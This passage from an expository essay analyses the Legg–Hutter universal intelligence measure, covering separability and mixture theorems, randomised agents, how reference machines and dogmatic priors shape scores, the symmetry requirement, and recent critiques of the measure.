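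In an environment that gives a reward of 1 if the agent's first action is L and no reward otherwise, an agent's expected total reward is its probability of starting with L. This environment separates the agents that start with L at least half the time from the rest. It also discerns the agents whose first action is certain, because their expected total is exactly 0 or 1 and every other agent's is strictly between. It does not separate these agents from the rest, and Theorem 31 implies that no environment can.

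By the theorem, a set is separable if and only if it is discernable and both the set and its complement (all the other agents) are closed under mixing. A set is closed under mixing if every mixture of its members is also a member. The "only if" part follows from averaging. If all members earn more than, say, 0.5, then so does any mixture of them, so the mixture can't be in the complement.

For the "if" part, suppose that an environment discerns the set but does not separate it. Then some non-member's total must lie between the totals of two members, or some member's total must lie between the totals of two non-members. In the first case, say the non-member earns 0.4 and the two members earn 0.2 and 0.6. An equal mixture of the two members also earns 0.4, and it is a member because the set is closed under mixing. But a member and a non-member can't earn the same in an environment that discerns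 the set. The same reasoning applies to the second case.

Suppose A and B are deterministic agents that take different first actions. Their mixture randomizes its first action, so the set of deterministic agents isn't closed under mixing. The mixture's expected reward can't be lower than both A's and B's, so no environment gives every deterministic agent a higher expected reward than every agent that randomizes.

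The theorem is mainly useful for showing that a set is not separable. Alexander and colleagues compare it to the Pumping Lemma, which computer scientists use to show that a formal language is too complex for a simple type of machine to recognize. To show that a set is separable, one still has to find an environment that discerns it.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had asked a related question in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They held everything in an environment fixed except the rewards, which could depend on the current state and action but not on the earlier history. They found sets of deterministic agents for which no such rewards could make every agent in the set earn more than every agent outside it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses one of their examples, in which the acceptable agents are those that choose different actions in two states. Suppose there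 are two possible actions and every agent passes through both states. The two agents that choose different actions then have the same combined reward as the two that repeat an action, since each pair collects each of the four possible rewards once. So the acceptable agents can't both earn more than the other two.

Rewards that depend on the history avoid this problem because they can be higher for choosing a different action the second time. Legg and Hutter's environments can give such rewards, but the limits that come from mixing still apply. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) gives a condition for Abel and colleagues' setting that resembles Theorem 31. It represents each agent as a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each state. A single reward can separate good agents from bad ones if and only if no weighted average of the good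 points is also a weighted average of the bad points.

### Does randomness help?

The distance between two agents is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same action after the same history. An agent is a strict local maximum if it scores higher than every other agent within some small distance, not counting agents that differ from it only after histories that its own actions rule out. By Theorem 42, strict local maxima are deterministic after every history that their own actions allow. The same is true of strict local minima.

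To see why, suppose an agent plays L or R with probability 0.5 each after some history it can reach. Make two copies that play L with probabilities 0.49 and 0.51 after that history but are otherwise unchanged. An equal mixture of the copies behaves just like the original, so the original's score is the average of theirs. If the copies score 0.30 and 0.32, the original scores 0.31. However small the change in probability, the original can't score higher than both copies, so it is not a strict local maximum.

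Alexander and colleagues conclude that agents gain nothing from genuine random number generators, such as expensive quantum ones. Theorem 42 doesn't prove this, because it only describes agents that beat all their neighbors. It doesn't rule out a randomizing agent that ties with some of its neighbors and outscores every deterministic agent. Proving the conclusion would require showing that for every randomizing agent, some deterministic agent scores at least as high.

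If rewards are never negative, then for any agent that chooses randomly, some deterministic agent scores at least as high. By Kuhn's theorem, the random agent is equivalent to one that makes all its random choices in advance, one for each possible history. Each possible set of choices defines a deterministic agent, and the original agent's score is the average of these agents' scores, so at least one of them scores as high as the original. The argument also works with negative rewards if every agent's expected running total always stays between −1 and 1. But it does not identify the deterministic agent, and choosing randomly may take much less computation than searching for it.

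Randomness can also matter if the goal is to do well in every environment instead of on average. One such standard, strong asymptotic optimality, requires in its approximate form that in every environment of some class, the agent's expected future reward eventually comes within a fixed margin of the best possible and stays there. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later ones are discounted. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, cite a 2011 proof by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic agent, not even AIXI, meets this standard for any margin below 1/4. Kim and Lee's own agent takes a random action with a small fixed probability at every step. It can meet the standard for any positive margin if one of the predictors it starts with is correct about the agent's future rewards.

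## Do these results make the definition of machine intelligence less arbitrary?

The last theorem in the 2023 paper turns the mixture formula on environments. A mixture environment behaves as if someone had drawn one of several environments by lot at the start and kept it throughout, without telling the agent which. The probability that it sends the observation and reward x after the history h is

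$$\frac{w_1 P_{\mu_1}(hx) + w_2 P_{\mu_2}(hx) + \cdots}{w_1 P_{\mu_1}(h) + w_2 P_{\mu_2}(h) + \cdots}$$

where $P_\mu(h)$ is the product of the probabilities that μ gives to the observations and rewards in h, taking the actions as given. The list of environments can be infinite, as long as the weights add up to 1.

In Theorem 49, Alexander and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a weighted intelligence measure equals expected total reward in a single mixture environment. The three environments in the first worked example have weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. Dividing each weight by their sum, 13/32, gives probabilities of 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13. If a lottery with these probabilities picks the environment, the button-presser earns 0.62 on average and the board-game player 0.32. These are their old scores, 0.2531 and 0.1313, divided by 13/32.

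Choosing the weights therefore amounts to choosing one test. The theorem shows what a choice of weights implies, but it gives no reason to prefer one test to another.

In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander had proved that no single deterministic environment is a good measure of the intelligence of deterministic agents. In such an environment, everything a given agent will see and do is fixed in advance, so an agent that plays the same list of actions while ignoring what it sees earns just as much. The mixture environment avoids this problem because it picks an environment at random, and an agent has to watch what happens to work out which one was picked.

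With the Legg–Hutter weights, no computer can run this test. If one could, we could program an environment that never gives a reward and always sends whichever of two observations the mixture makes less likely. The mixture would then give the environment's first $n$ observations a probability of at most $2^{-n}$. But the environment is computable, so it has a fixed positive weight in the mixture, and the probability can never fall below that weight, which contradicts the bound when $n$ is large.

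### Where the theorem stops

Theorem 49 requires that, in every environment with a positive weight, each agent's expected running total of rewards stay between −1 and 1 after every round. If rewards are never negative, as in the 2007 measure, this follows from the limit on the final total, because the running total never falls. The theorem therefore covers that measure, up to a constant factor.

It does not cover the 2021 measure. An environment that gives rewards of 1, 1, −1 and then zeros forever is well-behaved because its total is 1, but its running total reaches 2 after the second reward.

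The paper gives no example of what goes wrong without the condition, but one is easy to build. Suppose an infinite series of environments take turns giving rewards, and environment n has weight $1/2^n$. In its turn, environment n gives a reward of 1 per round for $2^n$ rounds, then −1 per round for another $2^n$ rounds. It gives 0 at all other times. Every agent's total is 0 in each environment, so every agent scores 0. In the mixture environment, however, the expected running total rises to 1 and falls back to 0 during each turn. It never settles, so there is no expected total reward for the score to equal.

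One can leave out the environments that break the condition. This preserves symmetry, because an agent's running total in the dual of μ is always the negative of the dual agent's running total in μ. An environment and its dual therefore either both meet the condition or both break it, and the cancellation behind the symmetry theorem works as before.

### How much the reference machine matters

Switching reference machines changes Kolmogorov complexities by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one machine's language into the other's. If a predictor weights hypotheses by simplicity, the number of errors it makes on a computable sequence is at most proportional to the sequence's complexity, so switching machines adds only a limited number of errors. Leike and Hutter show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that agents have no such guarantee.

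Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and scores are scaled to the same range. AIXI, the agent with the highest score on a given reference machine, opens with some action, say L. An environment can give a reward of 0 forever after an opening L and 1 forever after any other opening, and a second reference machine can give this environment 99.9% of the weight. On the second machine, the original AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every agent that opens differently scores at least 0.999. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) made the general point that, with the right reference machine, any chosen environment can determine every agent's score to within an arbitrarily small margin.

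A subtler construction, the dogmatic prior, makes AIXI itself behave badly. It starts with any computable agent π, such as one that does nothing, and an environment ν built around it. ν behaves like the original weighted mixture of all environments as long as the agent does what π would do, and gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. The dogmatic prior gives ν a weight of 0.5 and the original mixture a weight of 0.005.

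While AIXI follows π, everything it sees is equally likely under ν and under the original mixture, so it never gets evidence against ν. It still assigns about 99% probability to any deviation leading to zero reward forever. Only the remaining 1% offers any reward for deviating, so AIXI expects less than 0.01 from it. AIXI therefore follows π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. In Leike and Hutter's example, a task gives reward for each correctly predicted bit. If π gets every third bit right, AIXI does too, and random guessing does better.

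An AIXI with a dogmatic prior built around a terrible agent therefore scores close to the minimum on the original measure. Also, any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score close to the maximum on some measure, because AIXI has the top score on its own measure and can be made to imitate that agent for as long as the rewards matter.

Leike and Hutter say that such machines should count as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank machines by how easily they simulate each other, and found that the process he used does not settle on an answer. Another idea is to insist on short translation programs between the chosen machine and some standard one. But the dogmatic machine above needs only 7 extra bits to run programs for the original machine. Translating in the other direction requires a description of π, which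 is short if π does nothing. One would also still have to choose the standard machine. Leike and Hutter leave their own question open: "But what are other desirable properties of a UTM?" (UTM stands for universal Turing machine.)

### Is symmetry the answer?

Alexander and Hutter offer symmetry as one way to make the definition less arbitrary. Alexander and colleagues add that the equivalence of weak and strong symmetry provides some justification for regarding symmetry as inherently desirable. The equivalence is weak support for this, since it shows that each requirement implies the other but doesn't show that either should be accepted.

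A better way to judge symmetry is to see what it does to the score. Neither paper carries out the following test. On a symmetric machine, an agent and its dual have opposite scores, so an agent's score is half the difference between the two:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)} \left( V_\mu^\pi - V_\mu^{\bar{\pi}} \right)$$

An environment thus affects π's score only to the extent that π gets more or less reward there than its dual. An agent that does nothing is its own dual, so it scores exactly zero on every symmetric machine. Symmetry therefore fixes the zero point and rules out Leike and Hutter's most embarrassing example.

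Symmetry also has a surprising drawback. Suppose an environment consists of a single game of chess, with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and nothing otherwise. An agent and its dual play identically until the first nonzero reward, which comes only when the game is over. The game therefore adds nothing to any agent's score, whether it plays like a grandmaster or a beginner. A match of several games can count, because the agent can learn from the first decisive result whether wins are rewarded. Including a rule book wouldn't help, since the dual environment contains the same rule book but punishes wins. Alexander and Hutter defend symmetry as neutrality between two conventions for writing down rewards, but it is also a substantial assumption that, before any reward arrives, winning is as likely to be punished as rewarded.

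Symmetry does not stop a machine from favoring a particular way of responding to rewards. Suppose an environment μ gives a reward of 0.1 after the agent's first action, whatever it is. It then gives 0.8 if the agent switches to the other action and −0.8 if it repeats the first one, followed by zeros. The earlier agent π, which repeats an action after a reward and switches after a punishment, does badly here:

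| Agent | Total in μ | Total in the dual of μ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| π | −0.7 | −0.9 | −1.6 |
| Dual of π | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Always L | −0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

One can symmetrize any machine, even one on which μ outweighs every other environment, by adding a keyword to its programs. μ and its dual then dominate the score on the symmetrized machine, so an agent that does more of what worked gets a strongly negative score, while one that does the opposite scores very high. Requiring symmetry between the actions as well wouldn't help, because μ already treats L and R alike.

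The same method can favor any deterministic agent that reacts differently to some history and its dual. Suppose an environment sends the agent the observations and rewards in that history, then rewards the action the agent takes next. The dual environment punishes that action and rewards the alternatives, and the agent, having seen the dual history, picks one of them. So some symmetric machine ranks this agent near the top. Symmetry narrows Leike and Hutter's result from all computable agents to those whose actions depend on the sign of their rewards, but those are the agents most worth comparing.

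Alexander and Hutter suggest that dependence on the machine could be useful, because there are many kinds of intelligence. For example, one could measure "chess intelligence" by choosing a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs. This is a reasonable use of the formula, though it gives up the idea that one score measures intelligence in general. It also requires people to state which machine they used, because a score means little without that information.

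### Recent uses of the score

*From AGI to ASI* bases its continuum from human-level AI to superintelligence on the Legg–Hutter score, but does not cite Alexander and Hutter's two papers or Leike and Hutter's. Genewein and colleagues write that people often consider the choice of reference machine irrelevant in the limit, because one machine can simulate another with a fixed overhead, but that it may matter in practice. The claim about the limit is right for prediction but wrong for AIXI's actions, because an AIXI with a dogmatic prior may never collect the experience that would correct that prior.

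They also consider restricting the measure to tasks of current and future human interest. Doing this strictly would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. A softer version would keep every task but give more weight to the interesting ones, and they suggest considering different reference machines to do this. This is the "chess intelligence" idea on a larger scale, and it makes human interests part of the definition.

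Their continuum requires only a large gap in score between human-level AI and superintelligence. If the superintelligence is better at virtually everything people care about, the gap will remain under many changes of weights. But someone could design a reference machine to eliminate the gap, so the argument needs at least an informal idea of which machines are reasonable.

Others keep the weighted sum but drop the universal set of environments. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a study of energy efficiency, starts from the Legg–Hutter formula, describes it as practically uncomputable, and replaces it with a weighted sum over a finite list of tasks. Performance on each task lies between 0 and 1, and the weights can vary with difficulty, whereas Legg and Hutter weighted environments by complexity. If performance means expected reward, the theorems about mixtures still apply to the finite version.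 This version can be calculated, but somebody has to choose the tasks and weights.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes these choices part of the definition. It measures a system's generality by its average performance over a stated distribution of tasks, with a stated budget of resources. Without a budget, the claim that a system is general has no stable meaning, because the same system may do much better with more computation. The Legg–Hutter framework cannot include a budget, since it treats an agent purely as a rule for choosing actions, however long they take to compute.

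*The Relativity of AGI* also defines a second score, the level of performance that a system reaches on all but a small fraction of tasks. Unlike an average, this score can be higher for a mixture of two agents than for either agent alone. Suppose there are two equally likely tasks, and the score ignores at most the worst 10%. One agent earns 1 on the first task and 0 on the second, and another does the reverse, so both score 0. Their equal mixture has an expected reward of 0.5 on each task, so if performance means expected reward, it scores 0.5. The averaging theorem therefore fails for this score, because the score rewards consistency across tasks.

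### Where should the rewards come from?

McCane (2026), in *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, raises a different problem. The Legg–Hutter measure assumes that someone has already specified the rewards, so McCane asks whether there is a natural choice. He proposes deriving rewards from the environment itself, using a resource such as program length, running time or energy. Each resource gives a different reward, and the choice also determines whether the measure is computable. Counting actions gives a version computable in polynomial time, while one version based on program length is uncomputable.

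This replaces a choice of rewards with a choice of resource, and there are far fewer resources to choose from. It also conflicts with the idea behind symmetry. On a symmetric machine, every reward scheme has the same weight as its opposite. If an environment has one canonical reward scheme, the opposite scheme is not canonical (unless all the rewards are zero), and there is no obvious reason to give it equal weight.

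McCane would also replace the single score with two, one for how close an agent comes to the best possible performance and one for how quickly it improves with experience. The Legg–Hutter score combines these, because slow learning reduces total reward.

### Objections to Occam's razor and to a single scale

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to the quality of decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The paper considers decisions with missing data, where several hypotheses can fit everything one knows and their fit gives no reason to favor the simplest. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) goes further, taking Leike and Hutter's results to suggest that simplicity may have no correlation with objective performance, because complexity is a property of how we describe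 things and not of what they do. It proposes measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system generalizes from examples.

These objections threaten the weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$, but not the theorems about symmetry and mixtures, which don't depend on Occam's razor.

Pluralists object to adding up the results at all. According to *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025), the formula assumes that we can meaningfully compare performance in different environments and combine it into a single number. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* examines a related assumption, that we can rank all intelligences in a single order. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion sometimes depend on this assumption, since intelligence can't grow exponentially unless there is a scale to measure it on.

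The problem remains if we rank one agent above another only when it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent would then rank above another. Suppose agent A does better than agent B in some environment. Then there is some history after which they act differently. Another environment can reproduce this history and then give a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts as B would, and 0 forever to any other, so B does better there. If all computable environments are included, AIXI isn't even better than an agent that does nothing until someone chooses the weights.
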